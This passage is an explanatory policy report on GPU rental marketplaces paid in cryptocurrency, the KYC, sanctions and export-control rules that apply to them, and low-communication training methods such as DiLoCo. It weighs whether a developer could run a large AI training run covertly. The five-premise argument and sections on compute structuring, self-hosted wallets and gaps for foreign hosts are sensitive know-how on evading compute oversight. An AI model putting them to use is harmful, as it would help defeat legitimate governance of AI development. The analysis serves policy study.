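# Token-paid GPU rental marketplaces and the financial oversight of covert AI training

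## How GPUs are rented for tokens, and the argument that this is a gap

A graphics processor, or GPU, is a chip that carries out many arithmetic operations at the same time. Companies train large AI models on thousands of GPUs at once, and a company that owns too few usually rents more from a cloud provider that runs its own data centres. A *GPU marketplace* instead matches renters with many independent owners. SemiAnalysis' *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, a guide to the GPU rental business, compares these services to Amazon's marketplace and notes that they own no GPUs.

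An owner who puts a machine up for rent is called a *host*. Many hosts are data centres with idle hardware, but private individuals have begun to join them. In early 2026 the marketplace Akash Network opened sign-ups for Homenode, a programme that lets people rent out GPUs such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 from home (Javed, 2026, *Q1 2026 Report*). Akash designed Homenode for running finished models rather than training new ones.

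Many GPU rental marketplaces accept cryptocurrency, and some ask customers little about who they are. This might attract someone who wanted to train a large AI model in secret. Whether they could succeed, and whether the payments would reveal the training, depends on how these services work.

A *blockchain* is a ledger with identical copies on many computers, and anyone can read a public one. Information recorded on the ledger is *on-chain*, while information held only in a company's or a machine's own records is *off-chain*. A *token* is a unit of cryptocurrency that a project issues to charge for its service or to reward hosts. Token prices swing, so many users prefer a *stablecoin*, a cryptocurrency meant to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The company that issues a stablecoin can often freeze balances. This is true of USDC, which several GPU services accept.

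Users spend all of these from a *wallet*, the keys that control an address on the ledger. With a *self-hosted* wallet, only the user holds the keys, and no wallet company knows the user's name. The address's history is still public, so the user is *pseudonymous*, meaning visible under a lasting label that does not itself reveal a name. Exchanges, and other businesses that trade, transfer or hold cryptocurrency for customers, count as *virtual asset service providers* under anti-money-laundering rules. They must establish who their customers are, through checks called *know your customer*, or KYC. Whether the same duty applies to a GPU marketplace, which sells computing power, is a harder legal question.

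### One rental from start to finish

Akash is the easiest marketplace to follow because it handles both the matching and the settlement on a public blockchain. It prices computing power in ACT, a credit worth about one dollar. To start a rental, the renter gets ACT either by exchanging AKT, Akash's own token, from a wallet or by paying with a bank card on Akash's website. Akash Network's *Core Concepts* also describes a $100 free trial for new users that requires no wallet.

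Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle* describes the rental process. The renter writes a short file that lists the programs to run, the processors, memory and GPUs they need, and the highest price they will accept. Posting the request to the blockchain opens an *order* and moves a deposit of at least about 5 ACT into *escrow*, an account from which the network's software will pay the host. Hosts watch for new orders and have about five minutes to bid at or below the renter's maximum price. Blockworks' *Akash Network Token Transparency Filing* describes this as a reverse auction, since the sellers compete for the buyer. Hosts also put down a deposit with each bid and get it back when the bid closes; according to Akash Network's *How does the Marketplace work?*, free bidding would harm the network's performance and security.

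The renter compares the bidders on price, location and reputation and accepts one, which creates a *lease* that fixes the price and reserves the hardware. The work then moves off-chain. The renter sends the *manifest*, the detailed instructions for the job, directly to the host, whose machine downloads the software and typically starts it within a minute.

The escrow account pays the host each time Akash adds a block to its ledger, about every six seconds. At a price of 0.01 ACT per block, a lease costs $6 an hour, $144 a day and $1,008 a week. The lease ends when the renter closes it, when the deposit runs out or, rarely, when the host withdraws. Any unspent credit goes back to the renter.

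The host receives ACT, which cannot be transferred to anyone else. To cash out, the host converts it into AKT at the current price and sells the AKT. When a renter hands in B units of AKT at a price of P dollars each, the network takes them out of circulation and creates B × P units of ACT. When A units of ACT are converted back later, at a price of Q dollars per AKT, the network releases A / Q units of AKT. Akash Network's *Burn Mint Equilibrium On Akash*, the design document for this system, gives an example in which $1,000 of credit takes 877 AKT at a price of $1.14. If AKT has risen to $1.50 by the time of payout, the 1,000 ACT convert to 667 AKT; if it has fallen to $0.90, they convert to 1,111. The amounts stay fixed in dollars for both renter and host, and the supply of AKT grows or shrinks to make up the difference.

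In that document, hosts receive AKT directly. Javed reports that in the version that went live on 23 March 2026, they receive ACT first and choose when to convert it. Akash replaced its previous arrangement, which let renters pay in USDC, because it had allowed usage to grow while demand for AKT weakened. If the AKT that the network has set aside falls below 90% of the value of the outstanding credit, the design halts the creation of new ACT, and renters can keep a lease alive with AKT instead.

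A renter who wants machines from many owners can ask for several groups of machines in a single request. Each group gets its own order, bids and lease, possibly with a different host. The hardware in a lease cannot be expanded later, so a renter who needs more has to open a new request.

Some of this may change. Holders of AKT voted to leave Akash's own blockchain for Solana, a larger public one, in a vote that closed on 2 November 2026. The vote covers only the token, and moving the marketplace requires a further proposal that has no date yet (Daodu, 2026, *Akash Network Is Moving its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain*). *Akash Announces Migration to Solana* (Akash Network, 2026) gives 24 months for migrating the underlying infrastructure. Akash also plans to let renters book standard eight-GPU machines one or more months ahead. *Akash Unveils Akash Forwards, Bringing Commodity-Style Forward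 Trading to AI Compute* (Akash Network) schedules a pilot for early 2027, open at first only to certified participants.

### Four kinds of service

Akash is a marketplace that matches GPU owners with renters and settles payments on-chain. Three other kinds of service also connect GPU owners with cryptocurrency, and a secret training run would look different on each.

io.net, Aethir and Render pay hosts in their own tokens but do the matching, or at least most of the work, off-chain. According to the help page *What are IO Credits?*, an io.net customer can buy credits worth one dollar each, by card or in USDC, and spend them on the company's cloud service. The host receives IO Coin, the project's token, which the customer may never handle. Another io.net page, *Rewards and Fees*, presents this arrangement as a way to do without escrow.

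Aethir asks more of customers before they can rent a server. Aethir's *Get Started* has them fill in an application form with their contact details and then acquire ATH, the project's token. In *Aethir*, a review for the cloud ranking ClusterMAX 2.0, Nanos, Nishball and Patel count the form as a drawback because it prevents self-service. Aethir says hosts register their servers, stake them (put up a guarantee for good service) and earn ATH through fees and rewards.

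Render is more like Akash. *AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (Mafrur, 2025) describes Render as a network where clients spend RENDER tokens on 3D graphics or AI work and machine owners earn them for verified jobs. As of April 2025, Render recorded job data on-chain, while the computation ran off-chain.

Vast.ai is an ordinary company that runs a marketplace on its website and has no token. Renters buy credit in advance. According to the documentation page *Billing*, they can pay by card through the payment company Stripe or with cryptocurrency through BitPay and Crypto.com. Vast.ai pays hosts through services such as PayPal and Wise. Cryptocurrency is only a way to buy credit, and the rental itself doesn't use a blockchain.

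In a token-rewarded training network, the organisers announce a model they want to train, GPU owners join with their machines, and the network pays them tokens for useful work. Participants rent nothing from the network. Templar, which grew out of the token network Bittensor, and Psyche, a project of the start-up Nous Research, organise shared public training runs in this way. In early 2026, more than 70 independent operators on Bittensor trained Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, calls this the largest decentralised pretraining effort to date and reports that the model matched commercially deployed open-weight models on standard benchmarks.

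Such a run departs from usual practice. In *pretraining*, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns from a large body of data. This normally takes place on GPUs under one roof, because they constantly exchange results over very fast links, called the *interconnect*. *Low-communication training* methods let separate *nodes* (each a single machine or a tightly wired group of machines) train one model while exchanging data rarely or in compressed form.

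*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes between distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates work across distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, and decentralised training, in which a community supplies the machines and no central organisation directs them. A secret run on rented GPUs would have more in common with GPT-4.5 than with Covenant-72B, because one coordinator would choose the model and keep the result, while the hosts would only supply hardware. Templar and Psyche would be poor places to hide a secret run, since their runs are public. They matter to the argument mainly as evidence of what scattered machines can do.

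Tokens also loosen the link between what renters pay and what hosts earn. Wu describes these tokens as a currency, an incentive and an investment vehicle all at once. Many networks subsidize early growth by giving hosts newly issued tokens on top of what customers pay. For every dollar that customers spend on Chutes, Bittensor's leading sub-network, it hands out $20 to $40 in token rewards. A host's income on such a network is a poor guide to how much computing customers bought. Income is a better guide on Akash, because each lease draws on a deposit from a particular renter.

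### What counts as a large run, and hidden from whom

The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. One such operation is a FLOP. Three thresholds serve as yardsticks for a "large" run:

- 10^24 FLOP, above which Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 that an international agreement should ban training;
- 10^25 FLOP, above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, so that its developer must notify the European Commission;
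- 10^26 FLOP, above which California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced models, treats a model as a frontier model.

Researchers often count computing power in *H100-equivalents*, each equal to one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second in the number format usually used for training. If a training run achieves 40% of that rate, 1,000 H100s need about 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in the same time would take 10,000 H100s, and 10^26 would take 100,000. Scattered machines connected by slow links would need longer because they spend time waiting for data.

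Lawmakers use such thresholds because, as Kryś and colleagues put it, computing power is a rough proxy for what a model can do. A developer could try to evade them through *compute structuring*, which means splitting a training run among several providers so that no part reaches a reporting threshold. If ten providers each carried a tenth of a 10^25 run, each would see only 10^24. The developer's legal duties would still depend on the total, but only the developer would readily know it.

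No general ban on large training runs exists. The ban at 10^24 is a proposal, and no current law prohibits a run above 10^25 or 10^26 because of its size alone. A *covert training run* here means one hidden from an authority that has a right to know of it, or would have that right under a future agreement. For example, a company might hide its identity to rent advanced chips that export controls keep it from buying, or a developer might conceal a run that the EU or California requires it to disclose. Under a future agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose, the run itself would be illegal.

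The difference affects how much secrecy a developer needs. Someone evading export controls has to hide their identity but may not care who sees that a large computation is under way. Under a ban, a developer would also have to hide the computation.

### The argument in five premises

The worry that GPU marketplaces leave a gap in oversight comes down to five premises and a conclusion.

1. The buyer goes unidentified. A person can rent GPUs and pay for them without any business along the way establishing who that person is.
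2. Scattered machines can train one model. Nodes that belong to different hosts, with ordinary internet connections between them, can together carry out a pretraining run.
3. A renter can obtain enough machines, of a suitable type and for long enough, to reach the size of run in question.
4. The hosts do not notice. None of the owners recognises that a rented machine is part of a large training run, or none reports it.
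5. The payments do not reveal the run. An investigator who follows the money, on-chain and through exchanges and payment companies, would not discover that someone is training a large model.

Conclusion: a large training run could escape financial oversight.

Kryś and colleagues make part of this argument about cloud providers in general. They argue that a malicious actor could split a training run into smaller workloads and run them in parallel at different providers. This would be hard to detect unless the providers shared information, and they think work on KYC schemes and workload monitoring is moving too slowly. They leave open how likely anyone is to try it. They also expect the companies with the most GPUs to stay ahead, because low-communication methods change how a developer can use computing power without reducing how much a model needs. When customers pay in tokens, the provider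 may also know them only by a wallet address, and the money may not pass through a bank.

All five premises have to hold for the same training run. The covert developer needs a marketplace that both rents to strangers and has enough GPUs suited to the training method. It therefore proves little that one marketplace rents to strangers, a different network lists many GPUs, and a public project has trained a 72-billion-parameter model across dozens of operators.

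The premises are also in tension. A renter who spreads the work over more hosts reveals less to each, but signs more leases, creates more payment records and relies more on slow connections. Renting whole clusters from a few data centres makes training easier, but those businesses have more reason to check who their customers are. The size of the training run may also matter, since a run of 10^24 FLOP could escape detection where one of 10^26 could not.

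This conclusion applies only to financial oversight. Even if payment records don't reveal a training run, it could still be discovered through a host's complaint to the marketplace, an informant on the developer's staff, or the finished model once somebody uses it.

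## Who must know the customer when computing power is sold for cryptocurrency

Three sets of rules, often lumped together as "KYC", are relevant to the first premise, that the buyer goes unidentified. Financial law requires certain businesses to identify the people whose money they handle. Rules for cloud companies would require the seller of computing power to identify the renter. Export controls cover the chip itself and require suppliers to find out who will end up using it. A renter who has shown a passport to a cryptocurrency exchange may therefore still be unknown to everyone who rents them a machine.

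### Financial law

US anti-money-laundering rules require *money services businesses* to register with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), run a compliance programme, keep records and report suspicious transactions. A cryptocurrency company usually falls into this category as a *money transmitter*, a business that accepts currency or a substitute for it from one person and passes it to another person or place.

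FinCEN issued guidance in May 2019 on how this definition applies to cryptocurrency. Someone who spends their own cryptocurrency on goods or services is only a user and does not have to register. A host that rents out its own machine and keeps the payment is not a money transmitter either, since it does not pass the money on to anyone else.

A marketplace is a harder case because it takes the renter's payment and passes most of it to the host, but an exclusion probably applies. According to a legal commentary on JD Supra, FinCEN does not treat projects that raise money by selling new tokens as money services businesses if they handle value only as a necessary part of selling some other product or service. The exclusion generally covers the fundraising, unless the project issues the token as a substitute for currency.

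The closest case to GPU rental in FinCEN's guidance is cloud mining, in which customers rent computing power to earn newly created cryptocurrency. FinCEN treats the operator's payments to these customers as part of the service the operator sells. If the operator also holds wallets for them, it becomes a money transmitter.

By that reasoning, Vast.ai has a good claim to the exclusion, because its customers buy credit in advance and spend it on GPU time. So does io.net when it sells dollar credits for its own cloud service. A marketplace that let customers keep a balance of a tradable token and send it anywhere would have a much weaker claim.

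How the rules apply to Akash is less clear. Its credit, ACT, is non-transferable, so it makes a poor substitute for currency. But renters can put in AKT and hosts can take out AKT, which trades on exchanges. If this counts as transmitting value, FinCEN's definition of a transmitter would cover the owners or operators of the blockchain application. However, many independent parties run Akash's ledger, and the escrow account is part of the network's software. The guidance does not settle who the operator of such a marketplace would be.

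International standards lead to a similar conclusion. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body whose anti-money-laundering standards most countries write into their own laws. Under those standards, activities that make a business a virtual asset service provider include trading, transferring or holding cryptocurrency for others, and providing financial services connected with an issuer's sale of tokens. Selling computing power is not on the list, and a seller who accepts tokens as payment is acting for itself. A marketplace that holds renters' tokens and forwards them to hosts comes closer to the definition. FATF does not treat software as a provider, but it may treat the people who control an arrangement as one.

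The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation also covers a list of services, which includes custody, exchange and transfers on behalf of clients but not the sale of GPU time for cryptocurrency. In addition to the usual identity checks, an exchange in the EU must assess whether a customer controls a self-hosted wallet when the customer sends more than €1,000 to it. This can tie a name to the money that first went into the wallet, but nobody has to repeat the check when the wallet is used to pay for GPUs.

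The businesses with clear duties are therefore those that handle the cryptocurrency before or after the rental, such as exchanges, payment companies and stablecoin issuers. A renter who buys AKT or USDC on a regulated exchange has to identify themselves there. Under FinCEN's guidance, payment companies that accept cryptocurrency on behalf of merchants are money transmitters too. BitPay, one of the companies Vast.ai uses, does this, but its main customer is the merchant and it may know less about the person paying. Stablecoin issuers identify those who buy coins from them or redeem them, but a coin can pass through many wallets in between. Cryptocurrency can also move between self-hosted wallets without involving any business covered by these rules.

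Sanctions law applies whether or not a business has know-your-customer duties. Americans may not deal with people and companies on the Treasury's blocking lists, and they may do very little business with places under embargo. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can fine a company that did not know whom it was dealing with. In 2021 BitPay agreed to pay OFAC $507,375 because people in Iran, North Korea, Crimea and elsewhere had paid merchants through its service. BitPay had screened the merchants but had not acted on the location data it held about the buyers.

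A GPU host in Texas who knows a customer only by a wallet address faces the same legal risk under sanctions, with less information. Sanctions only forbid dealings with particular parties and places, so they give a host a reason to identify renters but do not require it to do so.

### The proposed rule for cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed making sellers of computing power responsible for knowing their customers (*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). The original concern was foreign hackers, who rented American servers for theft or espionage and moved to new ones before investigators caught up. Foreign resellers of American capacity might not have kept track of who their customers were.

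The proposal drew on two presidential orders. Executive Order 13984, of January 2021, directed the department to propose rules requiring US providers to verify foreign customers' identities. Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, added a requirement that providers report to the government whenever a foreign person did business with them to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The report would identify the person and disclose the training run. Providers would also have to make sure their foreign resellers verified customers.

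AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have to obtain:

- the customer's name, address, email address and telephone number;
- the means and source of payment, including any cryptocurrency wallet address;
- the internet addresses from which the customer used the account, with the date and time of each access;
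- for a company, the names of its beneficial owners, meaning people who own at least 25% of it or exercise substantial control.

The provider would then have to verify the customer's identity, through documents or by other means, and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. It would also need a procedure for customers it could not identify, setting out when it would refuse, restrict or close their accounts.

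For token-paid rentals, the wallet address is the most useful item on the list. An investigator can already see which address paid for a lease on Akash, and a provider's record would connect that address to a name.

The proposed definition of a provider would cover much of the GPU rental business. It applies to any US person who offers "infrastructure as a service", meaning processing, storage or other basic computing resources on which customers can run software of their choice. It covers shared machines, whole servers and trial offers, which would include a free trial like Akash's. It sets no minimum size, so someone in Ohio who rents out one GPU from home appears to fit it and would need a written identification programme, though one suited to the size of the business.

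The proposed rule fits a blockchain marketplace less well. Its duties depend on an *account*, defined as a formal business relationship in which the provider records the details of transactions. An Akash lease leaves detailed records, but the two parties may know each other only by their blockchain addresses, and whether they have a formal business relationship is debatable. Many hosts are also outside the United States. A foreign host with its own hardware abroad is neither a US provider nor a reseller of US capacity, so the rule would cover only some of the machines on a marketplace with hosts in many countries.

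The rule would also do little about American customers. A provider would have to exercise reasonable diligence in checking a customer's claim to be a US person. Once it had established that the customer and all beneficial owners were US persons, the remaining requirements would no longer apply. Most of the rule would therefore not cover an American developer hiding a training run that California requires it to disclose.

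Providers would have to report a transaction only if they *knew* it could allow a foreign person to train a covered model. When the machines belong to different owners, a host that supplies one node out of a hundred may not know this, in which case it would not have to report.

Some commenters on an earlier version doubted that identification would work at all, since capable attackers could get around it. Most commenters expected it to burden providers. Commenters also told the department that US cloud companies had no uniform practice for opening accounts, although most companies asked for an email address and a payment method.

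President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports and the duties concerning resellers. Executive Order 13984 remained, and it still provided a basis for requiring US providers to identify their own foreign customers. However, AGORA still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, and proposed rules are not binding. When the government addressed cloud customers again in November 2026, it used export controls.

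### Why renting a chip was not clearly an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs US export controls, decides which chips companies may send to which countries. Renting fits awkwardly into this system. If a company in Beijing rents a GPU in Malaysia, the chip stays in Malaysia and only data crosses the border.

For years BIS held that providing computing capacity was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that a company providing this capacity falls outside the export rules because it sends the user no goods, software or technology. BIS gave opinions on the subject in 2009, 2011 and 2014, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS. Cloud companies built their compliance systems around BIS's reading.

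In October 2023 BIS barred the export of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. BIS did not say whether a chip was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips therefore appeared free to rent them abroad, and reportedly did so on a large scale.

BIS (2026) announced a rule on 15 November 2026 to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions in this way. It has been in force since 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives companies from certain countries more than a set amount of computing power. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau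 or any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

BIS sets the limit at 12 million units of *total processing performance*, a measure based on a chip's peak speed and the length of the numbers it works with. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), an H100 counts for 15,832 units, so 758 of them exceed the limit, as do 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. At 40% of their peak rate, 758 H100s would need about 38 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and just over a year to reach 10^25. The rule can therefore apply to clusters near the lower end of the size needed for a large training run.

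WilmerHale notes that the rule applies to anyone in possession of the chips, including a data centre operator that had no part in importing them. Suppose a data centre in Norway buys servers for its own use and later rents them through a marketplace to a Chinese company. That change of use needs a licence if the company's access exceeds the limit. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers indirect access, so going through an intermediary does not avoid the licence requirement. Computing that serves only to recommend products or content is exempt, but the exemption does not cover training a general-purpose model.

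BIS also expects chip suppliers to obtain information about a data centre's customer checks, including whether companies from the listed countries own or control any of its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. Under this kind of indirect KYC, a foreign data centre that rents to wallet addresses may struggle to answer the supplier's questions and therefore to buy more servers.

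### How the export rule fits scattered hosts

An independent host with one eight-GPU H100 server has about 1% of the computing power that the rule allows. A renter would need 95 such servers to exceed the limit. Whether BIS would add them together depends on whether they are *linked data centres*.

Lawyers word the test slightly differently. Morrison Foerster write that linked facilities share resources, balance workloads *and* replicate data as a unified whole. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) uses *or* instead of *and*. Both say that digital links are enough, so distant sites can still count as linked. Machines in one training run share a workload and may well keep copies of the same model. But the renter connects them, and only during the run, whereas the test seems to be meant for a company with several sites. BIS could plausibly argue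 either way.

Even if the machines count together, the licence requirement depends on knowledge. Under export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a host cannot ignore obvious signs. But someone who rents out one server to an unknown wallet may have no idea that the renter has 94 others. A marketplace company that takes all 95 orders is much more likely to notice.

National Law Review notes that the rule covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, so data centres inside the United States fall outside it. The rule would therefore not apply to a Chinese company renting from hosts there, although sanctions or other export controls might.

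An older provision requires a licence for exports made on behalf of Chinese companies and others. BIS now says this provision has covered remote access since 2023 where such a company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it has invited companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call such assertions about earlier deployments contestable, and BIS's own past advice gives that view some support. If BIS is right, a good deal of renting was illegal for three years, though nobody treated it that way.

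### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

BIS had asked Congress for clearer authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted that its existing authority was enough. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, would provide that authority. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that BIS could regulate remote access to controlled items, issue licences for it and impose penalties.

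The bill, numbered S. 3519 in the Senate, has bipartisan sponsors there but had not passed that chamber by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Remote Access Security Act was not among them. If it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

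The bill would strengthen BIS's legal position if someone challenged the November rule in court. It would not by itself require a marketplace to identify anyone. BIS would still have to decide whom to regulate and what checks to demand.

The reach of that power would depend on which version became law. The Senate bill covers access through cloud infrastructure services by "foreign persons of concern." IAPS lists these as the governments of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Macau and Hong Kong, entities located or headquartered there, and people under their jurisdiction. The bill would not cover access by a developer in Brazil or Germany.

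The Senate bill defines cloud infrastructure using the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) definition of infrastructure as a service. GPU marketplaces fit this definition well because renters get access to processors and choose what software to run on them. IAPS objects that the definition leaves out managed platforms, where a customer can train a model without controlling the underlying machine, and recommends adding them. The House version is broader and appears to cover finished software as well, which could give BIS power over access to AI models.

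An individual host is a more doubtful case. NIST also expects a cloud service to pool its resources among many customers and to expand quickly when they need more. A marketplace with thousands of machines meets both conditions, unlike a single machine in someone's garage. But the Senate text is about access *through* a cloud service, so BIS could argue that someone who rents that machine through a marketplace is using the marketplace's cloud, even if the host does not run one. On Akash, BIS would then have to decide whether anyone operates the marketplace's cloud.

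### What marketplaces ask for in practice

Marketplaces have few legal duties, so they largely set their own entry requirements, and much of what anyone learns about a renter comes from the payment. The table lists the usual ways to sign up and pay at five services. These are minimum requirements, since a service may ask a particular customer for more.

| Service | What the renter provides | Who may know the renter's name | How hosts take part |
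|---|---|---|---|
| Akash | AKT from a wallet, or a bank card; no wallet needed for the free trial | The card's issuer, or the exchange that sold the AKT | They put down a deposit with each bid and receive ACT |
| io.net | A card payment or USDC for credits | The card's issuer, or the exchange that sold the USDC | They receive IO Coin |
| Aethir | An application form with contact details, then ATH | Aethir, if the details are true; the exchange that sold the ATH | They register and stake servers and earn ATH |
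| Render | RENDER tokens | The exchange that sold the tokens | They earn tokens for verified jobs |
| Vast.ai | A card payment through Stripe, or cryptocurrency through BitPay or Crypto.com | The card's issuer or the payment company | They receive money through services such as PayPal and Wise |

Aethir's form is the only step in the table where renters say who they are before any money moves, and the contact details they give are not proof of identity. Elsewhere, whether a renter can be identified depends mostly on whether they pay by card, because a bank has checked its cardholder and the payment leaves a record under that person's name. A stolen card or one in someone else's name would defeat this, but the same is true at an ordinary cloud company.

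Commenters on the Commerce proposal reported that ordinary cloud companies normally ask for an email address and a payment method. If so, a marketplace that takes cards knows roughly as much about a small customer as those companies do. Token payment differs because it can remove the bank from the transaction.

At Vast.ai, hosts may be easier to identify than some renters. PayPal and Wise, which pay the hosts, have to know who they are, but renters can pay with cryptocurrency. Someone looking for a covert developer needs to identify the renter, though an identified host can at least answer questions about a customer.

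### Where the law leaves a gap

A developer in a country under no US embargo might rent a few hundred GPUs from foreign hosts and pay from a self-hosted wallet. The financial rules do not require the hosts to identify this customer. The American cloud proposal, even if Commerce adopted it, would not apply to hosts abroad that use their own hardware. The November export rule does not apply either, because the developer is not from one of the listed countries. The law therefore does not require the hosts to identify the renter, however large the training run.

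A Chinese company doing the same thing faces tighter restrictions. The new rule plainly covers renting the equivalent of 758 H100s from one foreign data centre. Its text may also cover renting them from 95 independent hosts, but how BIS would apply it in that case is untested. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, so there is little enforcement to judge by.

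Sanctions raise a similar problem on a smaller scale. They already forbid an American host to rent to a blocked person. A host that sees only a wallet address can check it against the addresses OFAC has published, but it cannot recognise a blocked person who uses a new address.

The first premise holds best for sellers, since hosts and marketplaces can often lawfully rent out GPUs without knowing who the customer is. It is weaker when applied to every business involved in the payment. Most people get their cryptocurrency from an exchange, and an exchange that follows the rules will have their names on file. A renter goes wholly unidentified only if no such business dealt with them under their real name, or if those that did failed to check. Otherwise a record exists, though the company holding it may not know about the GPU rental.

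## Whether scattered GPUs can train one large model

An anonymous renter also needs machines that can work together, so the second premise is that scattered nodes can carry out one pretraining run over the internet. Several groups have done this publicly, so the premise holds for runs of some size. It is still unclear how large such a run can get and how much computing power it wastes.

### Why training needs fast links

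A language model learns by predicting the next word fragment in a text. (Developers call these fragments tokens, but they are unrelated to cryptocurrency.) After each batch of text, the training software computes a *gradient*, a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how to change each parameter to improve the predictions. The software then adjusts the parameters a little and goes on to the next batch.

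The simplest way to share this work is *data parallelism*. Every node holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. The nodes then average their gradients so that every copy gets the same update, and no node can start the next batch until it has the average. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, took about 235,000 of these steps, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review that draws on more than 100 papers.

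The time each exchange takes depends on the link:

- Inside a server, Nvidia's NVLink connects the GPUs. It gives each H100 up to 7.2 terabits (trillion bits) a second, counting both directions.
- Between servers in one data centre, InfiniBand networks reach 3.2 terabits a second.
- Over the internet, Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, had between 0.5 and 4 gigabits (billion bits) a second to work with, roughly a thousandth of the InfiniBand speed. A typical home connection uploads only about 60 megabits (million bits) a second.

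Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters and each number in the gradient takes 32 bits. Sending the gradient once takes a tenth of a second over InfiniBand, almost 11 minutes at 500 megabits a second, and an hour and a half from a typical home connection.

Epoch AI calculates that two home computers could synchronise a model of about 600 million parameters within ten minutes. That is a very small model by current standards. A connection of 60 megabits a second carries 36 gigabits in that time, or 18 gigabits each way, and each parameter takes 32 bits. For DeepSeek-V3, each step would take about eight days and the whole training run about 5,000 years.

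### Training longer between exchanges

Low-communication training gets around this mainly by making the exchanges rarer. The best-known method is DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Every node starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each node trains its copy on its own share of the text for H steps, without contacting the others.
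3. Each node subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. For node m, this gives the difference Δₘ = θ_old − θₘ, where θ stands for the full list of parameters.
4. The nodes exchange these differences and average them.
5. Each node applies the average to θ_old, adding some momentum from earlier rounds, and all of them continue from the result.

With H = 100, the nodes exchange data every 100 steps, rather than every step as in ordinary data parallelism. The original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance.

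Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated how fast the links must be for GPUs to spend half their time computing. A model with 10 billion parameters needs about 105 gigabits a second under ordinary data parallelism. Exchanging data every 100 steps cuts this to 1.4 gigabits a second, and every 300 steps to 0.5. A model with 405 billion parameters needs only slightly more, 0.7 gigabits a second at 300 steps. It has far more data to send, but each step also takes much longer, which leaves more time to send it.

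### Making each exchange smaller

Nodes can also send less data each time, for example by storing each number less precisely. When the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, across three continents, it used 8 bits per number instead of 32. Together with taking 100 local steps between exchanges, this reduced the traffic 400-fold.

Another way is to send only the largest changes. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) divided the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes from each block. Each change took 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position in the block. A block therefore took 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The nodes exchanged changes only every 30 steps, so total traffic was more than 4,000 times lower than with uncompressed data parallelism.

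Each node keeps a record of the 98% of changes it does not send and adds most of that record to its next update. Small changes that keep pointing in the same direction build up until they are large enough to send.

The remaining traffic can overlap with training. In Streaming DiLoCo, a refinement from 2025, nodes synchronise one group of parameters at a time and keep computing while the data travels. If sending takes less time than the local steps, the GPUs hardly have to wait.

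### Splitting the model between nodes

All of these methods require each node to hold the whole model. Each node must also store several working values for every parameter, which take up roughly a terabyte of memory for a model with 72 billion parameters. A server with eight Nvidia B200 chips has enough memory for this, but a gaming card with 24 gigabytes does not.

*Pipeline parallelism* gives each node only a few of the model's layers. A node sends its intermediate results, called *activations*, to the node with the next layers, and the gradients travel back the same way. The nodes must communicate at every step, but larger models spend relatively less time communicating, as *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) also notes in a short review of earlier work. As the layers get wider, the data to send grows in proportion to their width, while the computation grows with the square of it.

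Developers have learned to compress activations too. Pluralis, a company that builds software for this kind of training, trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters on more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs around the world.

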